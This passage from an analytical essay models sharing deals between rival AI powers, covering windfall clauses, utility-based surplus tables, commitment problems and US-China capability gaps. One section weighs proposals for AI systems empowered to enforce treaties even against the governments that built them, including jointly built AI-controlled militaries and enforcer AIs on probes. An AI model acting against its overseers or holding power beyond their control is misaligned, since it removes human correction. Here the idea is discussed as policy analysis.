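Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) challenged this last point with a mathematical model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Companies race to build transformative AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. A disaster destroys the prize for everyone. Winning is worth 1 to a company and a safe victory by a rival is worth 1 − e, so e measures how much worse it is to lose safely than to win. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the leader's best choice avoids disaster with probability Δ/e, or with certainty if Δ is at least e. A promise to donate part of the prize reduces e, which gives the runner-up less reason to cut corners and lets the leader be more careful.

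Suppose that e is 0.5, the lead is 0.25, and companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents. Without a clause, there is a 50% chance of disaster, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.5. A pledge of 62.5% of the prize is just enough to make the leader choose full safety. The leader keeps 0.375 and values the donations at 0.375, for a total of 0.75, so it gains from the clause even though it knows it is winning. The runner-up's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.56.

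Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon an early clause after learning one another's capabilities, but this is too optimistic on their own assumptions. If the lead is at least e, the leader is already perfectly safe, and any pledge only costs it money. In their standard example, with two companies, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e equal to 0.5, the chance of a lead that large is (1 − 0.5/2)², or about 56%. So in more than half of these races, the leader would reject the clause once capabilities were known, although both companies would have gained on average from signing before they knew their positions. The model is good evidence against the strong reading when a race is close and dangerous, but it supports that reading when the leader is far ahead.

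The nearest thing to a Windfall Clause was OpenAI's profit cap, which initially limited early investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California conditionally approved a restructuring that removed the caps, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. The company's nonprofit foundation kept control, as Fortune (2025) reported, and received a 26% stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi objects that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. The foundation also committed $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI, which Nolan (2025) describes as an attempt to soften objections. OpenAI made its promise when enormous profits were a remote possibility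 and weakened it as they came closer. That fits the claim that leaders become less willing to share, but it also suggests that promising early isn't enough.

Some companies have offered to share after becoming rich. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government between $22 million and $109 million (in 2015 dollars) for social welfare. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

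Similar pressures may explain the offers of late 2026. In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). At a valuation close to $1 trillion, those shares would be worth nearly $50 billion. The company has said little about who would benefit. Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America (The National, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*). Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

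These offers are smaller than what the Windfall Clause would require of a company that won. A 5% stake brings in roughly 5% of profits however large they become, whereas the clause's illustrative schedule would require more than that once profits pass about 1.3% of world output. The offers do show that companies well ahead of most rivals will still give something away when they fear what governments and the public might do to them, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less to fear.

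## What a sharing deal is worth at different odds

On the weak reading of the timing argument, agreement gets harder as one side pulls ahead. How much harder affects how long governments have to negotiate. It might already be too late if a deal lost most of its value once one power had a 60% chance of winning, but governments would have longer if it kept most of its value at 90%. In an appendix to *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse calculates how a deal's value changes with the odds for two powers, using a model simple enough to check on a calculator.

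### Two powers and one prize

Two powers, A and B, each hold 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and both know the odds. With a deal, they divide the 10,000 units in fixed proportions, whichever would have won.

The model measures utility as the base-10 logarithm of resources, so one unit has a utility of 0, ten units have a utility of 1, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. Every tenfold increase adds the same utility, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000, which makes both powers risk-averse.

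If they race, A's expected utility is 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 4p. A's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount with the same utility, is 10^(4p), because its logarithm must be 4p. Likewise, B's is 10^(4(1 − p)). At even odds, each is 10², or 100 units. The gamble yields about 5,000 units on average, but either power would accept a guaranteed fiftieth of that instead, because half the time it would lose nearly everything.

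The surplus is what remains of the total after each power has received its certainty equivalent:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The table shows how the value of a sharing deal changes as A pulls ahead. The last column is based on an equal split of the surplus, which is only one of many terms the powers could agree on.

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Surplus | A's share if they split the surplus equally |
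|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 58% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 70% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 82% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 96% |

The surplus is also the most that the two powers together would give up to get a deal. At even odds, they could spend 98% of all the resources on inspectors and still be no worse off than if they had raced. If one power had a 90% chance of winning the race, they could spend 60%.

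An even split gives each power 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7. A prefers that to racing as long as 4p is less than 3.7, so until its chance of winning reaches about 92%. B has the same limit, so an even split suits both whenever A's chance is between about 8% and 92%. Beyond that range they can still agree on unequal terms, until the surplus reaches zero at about 99.999%. (It doesn't last all the way to 100% because the winner and loser of a race hold 10,001 units between them and the deal divides only 10,000.)

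These figures make the deal look better than it would to a strong leader. A's gain is easier to judge as an increase in its chance of winning. At even odds, a guaranteed 5,000 units are worth as much to A as a 92% chance of victory, a gain of 42 percentage points. If A's chance is already 90% and the powers split the surplus equally, A gets 6,989 units, which are worth as much as a 96% chance. A's gain is then only 6 points, although the surplus is still more than three fifths of what it was at even odds. At 99%, the deal is worth as much as a 99.5% chance, a gain of half a point. A leader that slightly overestimated its chances, or suspected that B might cheat, could easily turn down a deal that it should accept according to the model.

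### How much depends on the assumptions

Moorhouse's numbers are illustrative, and different ones can change the result greatly. The next table keeps the total at 10,000 units and varies how much the powers value resources or how much the loser keeps. The loser keeps 1 unit unless the row gives another figure.

| Assumption | Surplus at 50% | Surplus at 90% | Surplus at 99% | Highest chance of winning at which a power accepts an even split |
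|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 | 92% |
| Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 1,000 and winner gets 9,000 | 4,000 | 1,530 | 173 | 73% |
| Square-root utility | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 | 70% |
| Linear utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Utility equal to resources squared | −4,142 | −2,649 | −950 | 25% |

If utility is linear, each extra unit is worth as much as the last, so a power's certainty equivalent is its average payoff. The two averages add up to the total, so any deal that gives A more than its average must give B less than its own. This is true at all odds, so neither power would have a reason to negotiate, let alone to hurry.

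In this model, a power that wants to dominate values resources by the square of their amount. The second 5,000 units are then worth three times as much to it as the first 5,000. At even odds, each power would want at least 7,071 units before giving up the race, but there are only 10,000 to share. Uncertainty doesn't make a deal possible, because both powers would rather gamble on winning everything than split the resources evenly.

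What the loser keeps is just as important. In a smaller example, Moorhouse gives two parties an even chance of 100 units or 25, with square-root utility. Each values the gamble at 56.25 units, and pooling gives each 62.5, only a ninth more. The gain is small because the loser would still get 25 units. The gain also shrinks in the main model if the loser keeps 1,000 units, which could happen either because the winner leaves it a tenth of everything or because industry grows too slowly for a head start to decide the outcome. The surplus at even odds then drops from 9,800 to 4,000, and a power with a 75% chance of winning would refuse an even split.

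The model is less sensitive to smaller changes of this kind. For example, the loser might keep its current 10 units if the winner expanded into space and didn't interfere with it on Earth. The surplus at even odds would then be 9,368, and each power would accept an even split as long as its own chance of winning was no higher than 90%.

A sharing deal can still produce a large surplus when neither power is likely to dominate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that neither power ever dominates and each ends up with 5,000 units, and a 10% chance of a race with even odds. Each power's certainty equivalent rises to about 3,380 units, which leaves a surplus of more than 3,200. Each power faces a one-in-twenty risk of total defeat, yet together they would give up almost a third of the total to avoid it. A government that doubts an intelligence explosion will happen can therefore have a strong reason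 to insure against it, if it cares about resources in the way the model assumes.

The argument also works if only one of the powers is risk-averse, although the shares are then less equal. If A has linear utility and B logarithmic utility, then at even odds A needs about 5,000 units to accept a deal and B only 100, which leaves a surplus of 4,900. A acts as B's insurer and gets between half and 99% of the total. Moorhouse describes a similar trade between Annie, who doesn't mind risk, and Bob, who does. They don't know how large the total will be, and at even odds each gets 100 units if it is large or 10 if it is small. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it is small. The trade raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66 and Bob's certainty equivalent from 31.6 to 35.5.

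### Which kind of utility suits a state

Logarithmic utility is most plausible for a state that mainly wants prosperity. In the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler uses it to argue that AI could make sharing far more attractive by vastly increasing total resources. Suppose two powers start with equal resources. If the total grows by half, an equal share multiplies each power's holdings by 1.5, while a 90% share multiplies them by 2.7 and brings almost two and a half times the gain in logarithmic utility. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, an equal share multiplies holdings by 1,000 and a 90% share by 1,800, but the gain in utility from the 90% share is only about 9% larger.

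Whether this discourages greed depends on what a greedy power risks. Trying for 90% might start a conflict that leaves the power where it began. In that case, it should try only if its chance of success is above 41% when the total grows by half, but above 92% when the total grows a thousandfold, which supports Drexler's conclusion. But if a power that fails still gets the remaining 10%, it should try whenever its chance is above 73%, however much the total grows, because a 90% share is always nine times a 10% share. A larger total makes sharing more attractive only when the race puts the growth at risk or could leave the loser with almost none of it.

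Drexler adds that logarithmic utility may exaggerate how much people care about very large amounts. Someone who spends $100,000 a year would be much keener to double that than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million, although logarithmic utility rises by the same amount in both cases. If leaders think about stars this way, they may accept smaller shares than the model predicts. But the essay treats the desire for power over others as a remaining problem, because a larger total does nothing to satisfy it.

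That desire is central to realism, a school of international relations. Realists stress that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to worry about its strength compared with others. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that scholars who were optimistic about cooperation had misunderstood this point. A state may refuse a beneficial agreement if its partner would gain more. Grieco calls such states "defensive positionalists" and proposes a formula for their utility, which Lieshout (1992) reproduces and criticises in *Neo-institutional realism*. In the formula, a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the gap between its partner's payoff and its own, where k measures how much the state minds gaps.

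In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from an agreement and its partner expects 60. The state's utility is its own gain minus the 35-unit gap multiplied by k, the weight it gives to that gap. If k is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it still cooperates. If k were 0.72, its utility would be −0.2 and it would refuse.

When this formula is applied to a fixed total of 10,000 units, A receives r and B receives 10,000 − r. The gap is therefore 10,000 − 2r, and A's utility is r − k(10,000 − 2r), or (1 + 2k)r − 10,000k. Because this is linear in r, A is neutral about risk however much it cares about its rival, and the surplus is zero at all odds. The result changes if each payoff in the formula is the logarithm of resources. With k equal to 1, an even split then suits both powers at even odds, but a power accepts one only if its chance of winning is at most 64%, compared with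 92% if it ignores its rival.

Grieco says that a gap in the rival's favour matters more to these states than one in their own favour. A single value of k can't express this, because it treats both gaps alike. Suppose a state values dominating at +1, equality at 0 and being dominated at −3. It would then prefer guaranteed equality to a race whenever its chance of winning was below 75%. So a state that cares only about relative power can still want a deal if it fears defeat more than it desires victory, and only a state that wants supremacy for its own sake gains nothing from sharing.

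How much states worry about gaps may also depend on their situation. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, uses a game-theoretic model to trace this worry to the constraints states face rather than to fixed preferences. In space, it would depend partly on whether a state with more resources could use them to attack one with fewer. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, a power with 30% of the total might feel quite safe beside one with 70%. It probably wouldn't feel as safe on Earth or early in an expansion.

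The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If two of ten states cooperate, for example, both gain on the other eight, even if one of the pair gains more. A race between only the United States and China is therefore the hardest case for cooperation. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist arguments and that Powell's model leaves out other reasons to fear a gap. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect weakens as the number of states rises, without relying on the assumptions Grieco had questioned.

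Lieshout's simpler criticism is that Grieco compares the two partners' gains with each other, but a state also has to compare an agreement with what happens if it refuses. A state may hate to see an ally gain far more than it does and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction. In a sharing deal, a power that expects to lose the race is far better off with a 30% share than with almost nothing, even though the other power gets 70%.

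Companies probably come closer to linear utility than states do. An investor who owns shares in two rival AI companies doesn't much mind which one wins, and so already has the insurance a deal would provide. Founders whose wealth and influence depend on one company lack that protection, and may be either more willing to share or more determined to dominate.

So the model is fairly accurate for a state that wants prosperity and safety from attack, but inaccurate for one that wants to be supreme. All of these utility functions are assumptions, not based on measurements of what a government would give up for a larger share.

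### Why waiting shrinks the surplus

As rivals wait, they learn more about who will win. Moorhouse shows that in this model the expected surplus falls as they learn, whatever the current odds.

First, today's odds must equal the average of tomorrow's. Suppose A's chance of winning is 50% now and both powers know that next year it will be either 10% or 90%. Those two outcomes must be equally likely for the average to be 50%. A government that expects its chances to improve should already have included the improvement in its current estimate. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The proof assumes that both powers have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, so it doesn't cover rivals who disagree about the odds.

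The second is that the surplus is a concave function of p, meaning its graph bends downwards everywhere. Its second derivative, −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is always negative. When a quantity varies around a fixed average, a concave function of it is lower on average than if the quantity stayed constant. So the expected surplus falls whenever news could change the odds. In the example, the surplus is 9,800 now and will be 6,016 next year whichever way the news goes.

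Waiting also lowers the expected surplus when one side is already ahead. If A's chance is 80% now and will be 70% or 90% next year, a fall to 70% would raise the surplus from 8,409 to 9,353, while a rise to 90% would lower it to 6,016. The average is 7,685, which is less than today's surplus. The proof works for any risk-averse utility, including logarithmic utility, because each power's certainty equivalent curves upwards as its chances improve, which makes the surplus bend downwards. With linear utility, the surplus stays at zero, so waiting doesn't reduce it.

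The economist Jack Hirshleifer found a similar effect in markets (*The Private and Social Value of Information*, 1971). In his model, people own claims to corn that pay out only in certain circumstances, and they can reduce their risk by trading claims before they know which circumstances will arise. If someone announces which ones will arise before trading begins, some claims become worthless and their owners have nothing left to trade. Risk-averse people would therefore pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. In the model of the two powers, each would give up as much as 4,900 of its 5,000 units to delay an announcement of the winner until after they had signed. Hirshleifer's owners no longer have this reason to fear the news once they have traded, and neither do the powers once they have a binding deal.

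Individuals have much more reason to seek this sort of information than the group does. In Hirshleifer's example with identical people, a public announcement leaves everyone's expected utility at 9.54. A person who learned the answer alone would raise their own to 10.21, or to 10.88 by speculating on it. Rival powers face the same temptation to find out privately how the race will end. A power that secretly discovered it was losing would hurry to sign an even split, so its rival might well distrust a sudden offer. People who disagree about the outcome may even pay to have it revealed, as racehorse owners do when each is sure their horse is the fastest.

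Information can also be useful enough to justify the loss of insurance. Hirshleifer's result applies fully only where people trade a fixed stock of goods. If they also produce goods, knowing the future helps them invest in the right ones. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, argues that public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to share the risk with others. Even free and accurate information can therefore leave society worse off when sharing is the better protection. Early warning might allow a power that is falling behind to catch up or find allies. The two-power model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that neither side can change the odds.

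Waiting could also help the parties understand what they are giving away. As a warning, Moorhouse cites the vouchers that Russia distributed to its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government that regarded other stars as worthless might make the same mistake.

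### What delay costs, and who gains from it

If the powers still reach a deal after a delay, the fall in the surplus overstates the harm from the delay. When the surplus drops from 9,800 to 6,016, the total is still 10,000 units, and the powers can still divide all of it. But the leader now has a better alternative to a deal and can demand a larger share. Seen from today, the harm is that neither power knows which of them will be making those demands.

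Suppose the powers start at even odds, wait until one of them has a 90% chance of winning, and then split the surplus equally. Each has an even chance of ending up with 6,989 units or 3,011. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth 4,587 guaranteed units, less than the 5,000 each could get by signing now. The next table repeats the calculation for longer delays.

| Leader's chance of winning when they sign | Share the other power receives | What waiting until then is worth today to each power |
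|---|---|---|
| 50% (sign now) | 50% | 5,000 |
| 80% | 42% | 4,937 |
| 90% | 30% | 4,587 |
| 95% | 18% | 3,880 |
| 99% | 4% | 2,052 |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 679 |
| No deal | – | 100 |

Each power loses just over 1% of the value of signing now if they wait until the odds are 80–20, 59% if they wait until the odds are 99–1, and 98% if they never sign. So in this model, the powers have little reason to rush because of ordinary news about who is ahead, but a very strong reason to sign before something settles the race. An intelligence explosion could move the odds from the top of the table to the bottom within months, perhaps faster than governments could draft a treaty.

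Moorhouse finds that when the powers always divide the surplus in the same way, the weaker one wants to sign early and the stronger one has a reason to hold out. Suppose A's chance is 80% now and will be either 70% or 90% next year, and the powers always split the surplus equally. If they sign now, A gets 5,789 units and B gets 4,211. Waiting is worth as much to A as a guaranteed 6,091 units, and as much to B as a guaranteed 3,759, so A would rather wait.

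B can solve this by offering A an extra 375 units today. A then gets 6,164 and B keeps 3,836, and both do better than by waiting. Such an offer is always possible in the model, because both powers dislike the risk that waiting adds. Moorhouse appeals to the Coase theorem, a result in economics that parties who can bargain freely will agree on an arrangement that wastes nothing. The gain in this example is small, though, because the two powers together value waiting at about 9,850 units, only 150 less than the 10,000 they share in an early deal.

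Actual bargaining could easily use up a gain of that size. In Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce it by threatening to stop cooperating if others cheat. Caring more about the future makes the threats more effective, but it also makes good terms more valuable, so states may hold out longer to get them. Fearon suggests this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War. States are also unsure of the least the other side would accept, and each can gain by overstating its own minimum.

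A permanent division of space resources would give states as strong a reason to hold out for better terms as any agreement could. Fixed percentages also lack the advantage that Brennan and Buchanan see in permanent rules, because everyone can tell at once who gets more. The large surplus doesn't make agreement easier either. At even odds, both powers would accept any split between 1–99 and 99–1, so they could argue over 98% of the total. Each would lose very little by holding out for another year. They could both want a deal and still be bargaining when the odds became lopsided.

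Even if they signed late, the deal could matter a lot to the weaker power. At 99–1 odds, an equal split of the surplus would give it 440 units, which is only 4% of the total but 44 times what it has today. In the model, the leader also gains something from a deal until it is practically certain of victory, which counts against the strong reading of the timing argument.

Inspections and other safeguards would use up resources, which would narrow the range of odds at which both powers gain from a deal. If they used up a fifth of the total, then with logarithmic utility and a loser that keeps 1 unit, the powers could still find terms that suited both of them until the leader's chance of winning reached about 98%. With square-root utility, that limit would fall to 88%, and if the loser kept 1,000 units, to 86%. On either of those assumptions, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would have nothing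 to gain from sharing.

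## Whether a promise the leader could break is worth signing

The two-power model assumes that whichever side turns out stronger will hand over the agreed share. But that side signed because it feared losing, and by then it no longer does, and no court could make a state with a decisive strategic advantage give up half the Sun's output.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem is the difficulty of making a promise credible when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that it can cause war even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. In one example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave them alone. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem,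 because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

Fearon's model of a rising state is closer to a race for space. Two states divide a resource in each period. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights for permanent control. Suppose the declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only 30% from the next period on. If one period's resource is one unit, the declining state would lose 0.2 units by fighting, and it values a unit next period at 0.7 units today. Fighting now is then worth 2.13 units to it. Accepting would be worth only 1.56 units, even if the rising state gave it the whole resource this period, because the rising state would demand 76% in every later period. Both states would prefer a guaranteed 70–30 split in the declining state's favour in every period to a war, but the rising state would abandon that split as soon as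 it grew stronger.

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this model on 72 students who played for money, using the same odds and costs. After each round, a pair had either a 70% or a 30% chance of playing another. Once the students had some experience, they rejected 63% of first offers when the chance was 70% and 51% when it was 30%. When the offer was at least half the resource, they rejected 61% and 45%. The direction fits Fearon's model, although the overall gap is only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Fear of a stronger rival explains only some of the rejections, since students also rejected half of first offers in the 30% games, where the model leaves room for a deal. They did so partly because the offers were lower than the model recommends.

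A power that expects to fall behind in AI could therefore prefer sabotage now to a share it doubts it will receive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning this way and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### How likely compliance has to be

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse notes that both sides can accept an attractive deal despite some chance that it will fail. How much risk they can accept depends on what happens to one side if the other cheats.

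At even odds, racing has an expected utility of 2 for each power, and an even split has a utility of log₁₀ 5,000, or 3.70. Suppose neither power has to do anything until the race is over. If the deal then collapses, each power has still had an even chance of winning, so a broken deal is also worth 2. If the deal holds with probability h, signing has an expected utility of 3.70h + 2(1 − h). This is more than 2 whenever h is above zero, so even a 1% chance of compliance makes signing worthwhile.

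Suppose that complying leaves a power exposed, perhaps because it has slowed its AI programme or shown inspectors where its data centres are. If its rival cheats, the exposed power is certain to lose and gets one unit, which has a utility of 0. Signing is then worth 3.70h, which beats racing only if h is above 2/3.70, or about 54%.

Most real agreements would fall between these two cases. If a cheated power still has a probability c of winning, signing beats racing when h is above (2 − 4c)/(3.70 − 4c).

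| Cheated power's remaining chance of winning | Chance of compliance needed to make signing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anything above zero |
| 40% | 19% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 0% | 54% |

A power therefore needs a good deal of trust in the leader to sign, even if signing means only a small sacrifice of position. The thresholds are higher if losing the race is less disastrous. A fully exposed power needs a 71% chance that the leader will comply under square-root utility, and 68% under logarithmic utility if the loser keeps 1,000 units.

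The stronger power needs more reassurance that the deal will hold, because it has a better position to lose. If A has an 80% chance of winning and the two split the surplus equally, a fully exposed A needs an 85% chance that the deal holds, while a fully exposed B needs only 22%. Yet A is also more likely to be able to break the deal later.

The wording of the promise matters less than what each side must give up before the other keeps its part. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a treaty that only divides sunlight nobody can yet collect, but such a treaty does little to stop the winner of the AI race from keeping everything. Limits on computing power and intrusive inspections would make the division more likely to survive, but they could leave a country exposed if it complied and its rival didn't. Governments could reduce this risk by each taking small steps at the same time.

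A party risks little by signing a promise that no one can enforce, so its signature is weak evidence that it expects to share. Fearon's 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement predicts that states which expect any deal to fail will not bargain seriously, though they may still sign vague agreements for other political purposes. American negotiators in the 1950s, for example, used arms control talks largely to win over public opinion. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over nuclear testing, which both sides could monitor. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was easy to enforce because each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric tests and resume its own.

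Some evidence also comes from people sharing much smaller risks. Barr (2003), in *Risk pooling and limited commitment*, ran an experiment with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages and found that they pooled more risk when outside enforcement was stronger. A related field experiment, *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (2008), found the same pattern. Surprisingly, both found that more information could go with less sharing. The 2008 paper suggests this may be because punishing people who break their promises has drawbacks of its own. Villagers have neighbours and reputations to consider, so the results are weak evidence of how a dominant state would behave. But they support the idea that people are less willing to insure one another when they can't count on being paid.

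### Four ways to support the promise

Moorhouse proposes four ways to make a sharing deal hold, and governments could combine them. Moorhouse is unsure whether these measures would be enough for such high stakes, but is more hopeful than not.

One way to hold the leader to its promise is balanced growth, in which both powers expand in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or takes too much. This works only if each can observe the other's resources, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Dividing resources into small pieces helps. Fearon finds that ceding territory creates a commitment problem serious enough to cause war only when even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes a state's military prospects. Sunlight is easy to divide finely, but a secret technical breakthrough could still change those prospects suddenly.

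Retaliation also has to be quick compared with growth. If a rival takes six months to notice cheating, a hidden industry that doubles every month will have grown 64-fold by then, while one that doubles every year will have grown by only about 40%. Moorhouse worries that the key technologies could be easy to build up in secret. If a cheater gained a decisive strategic advantage this way, its rival could no longer retaliate effectively.

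Under staged renegotiation, the first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Governments might sign this more readily because they could correct mistakes, but they would lose much of the benefit of agreeing while the leader was unknown. As calculated earlier, a lasting even split is worth 5,000 units to each power today, while terms agreed only when one power has a 99% chance of winning are worth 2,052. A short agreement therefore keeps its value only if it also stops either side from pulling far ahead while it is in force.

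Governments could instead give AI systems the authority to enforce the terms, even against the government that built them. Such a system might retaliate for a violation even when human leaders no longer saw any point in doing so. Moorhouse compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after the leadership had been killed, but expects that AI could match its response to the size of the offence. Another system might damage its own country's assets if the government broke the deal. Governments would struggle to prove to rivals that such systems would act as intended and had no hidden override. Political leaders might also find the idea too strange to rely on.

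The most ambitious option is an enforcer that both powers build together, such as an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either of them. In the past, any enforcer that powerful would have been an irresistible target for capture. Moorhouse hopes joint design could make an AI's motives easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. A more gradual version would merge some functions of the two states so that neither could easily act alone, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

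Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to other stars, where punishment could arrive millions of years too late. Every probe would carry an AI that kept a decisive strategic advantage within the new colony and stopped the colony from seizing resources that belonged to others. The paper acknowledges that this could lock in bad rules, and that a bug shared by every copy would endanger every colony. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules. The scheme also wouldn't solve the original problem, because someone must first stop a leader on Earth from launching probes without the AI.

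AI enforcement also has a timing problem. The parties know least about who will win before an intelligence explosion, when nobody has tested an AI enforcer. By the time governments can trust one, they may also know who is ahead. They could sign early and agree to build the enforcer later. Both sides would give up little if neither had to weaken itself in the meantime, but the emerging leader could then refuse to help build it.

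### Terms that follow power

An agreement can also fail to constrain a leader because its rules let the stronger party get its way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an online critique, makes this objection to a plan by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Under the plan, the United States and China make their use of AI chips visible to each other, and each can destroy the other's chips if it is willing to lose its own. Countries ban training methods that a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. In one scene, the two presidents settle a dispute by threatening and yelling at each other.

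According to the critique, states sign agreements to limit what they can bargain over, so they would hesitate to sign one that left disputes to be settled by force. Signing would also replace a vague danger from AI with a definite one, since a rival could cripple the economy at any time. Each government would expose itself before knowing whether the deal would hold. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, even if countries had to settle disputes case by case.

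A sharing deal is less open to this criticism if it fixes percentages in advance, because measuring how much sunlight each party has collected is easier than judging whether a training method is safe. But if the parties can renegotiate the percentages according to their strength, the deal gives the weaker one very little insurance.

### Why permanent terms are harder to agree on

A permanent deal avoids renegotiation, but it gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states must choose between two deals, and each waits for the other to give in. In the version where neither knows how much the other loses by waiting, the average wait is about 1.08 divided by the annual discount rate, or about 11 years at a rate of 10% and 22 years at 5%. States also hold out longer when they expect the benefits of cooperation to last longer. Fearon points out that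 border disputes, where any settlement should last indefinitely, often lead to long stalemates, while governments usually agree quickly on joint action to stabilise a currency.

Fearon's result counts against Brennan and Buchanan's claim that permanence makes rules easier to accept, but the result is strongest when only two deals are possible. If states can propose any compromise, bargaining theory doesn't clearly predict whether a longer-lasting deal will take longer to reach. In talks among many states, a state also has less reason to hold out because the others might agree without it, though a sharing deal could hardly leave out the United States or China.

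A deadline can break a stalemate. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. But in the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let similar deadlines pass three times. Nobody knows when an intelligence explosion would reveal a clear leader, so negotiators who saved their concessions for the last moment could easily miss it.

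## Is it really uncertain who will lead?

The United States leads China in AI models, in AI chips and in rockets. If that lead is safe, the winner is already known and the time for a fair deal has passed. In the two-power model, the leader turns down an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92% with logarithmic utility, or 70% with square-root utility. Nobody can measure that chance, so researchers can only measure the current gap between the rivals and guess whether it will last.

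### AI models

Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. The index combines results from many tests into one scale. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to figures the research group Epoch AI compiled up to the end of 2025.

More recent estimates vary with the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report imply a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers could not have prepared for the tests that aren't public. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a mathematics contest where the best American model scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software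 in other programming languages, it scored 44% and the American model 78%.

This makes it hard to interpret reports that the two countries are almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gave a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Six months later, the state-run China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A 3% gap could mean a lead of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on the test.

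In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios reported this under a headline that went too far, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, found that the model was well below the newest American models at hacking tasks. The blogger Zvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four months behind.

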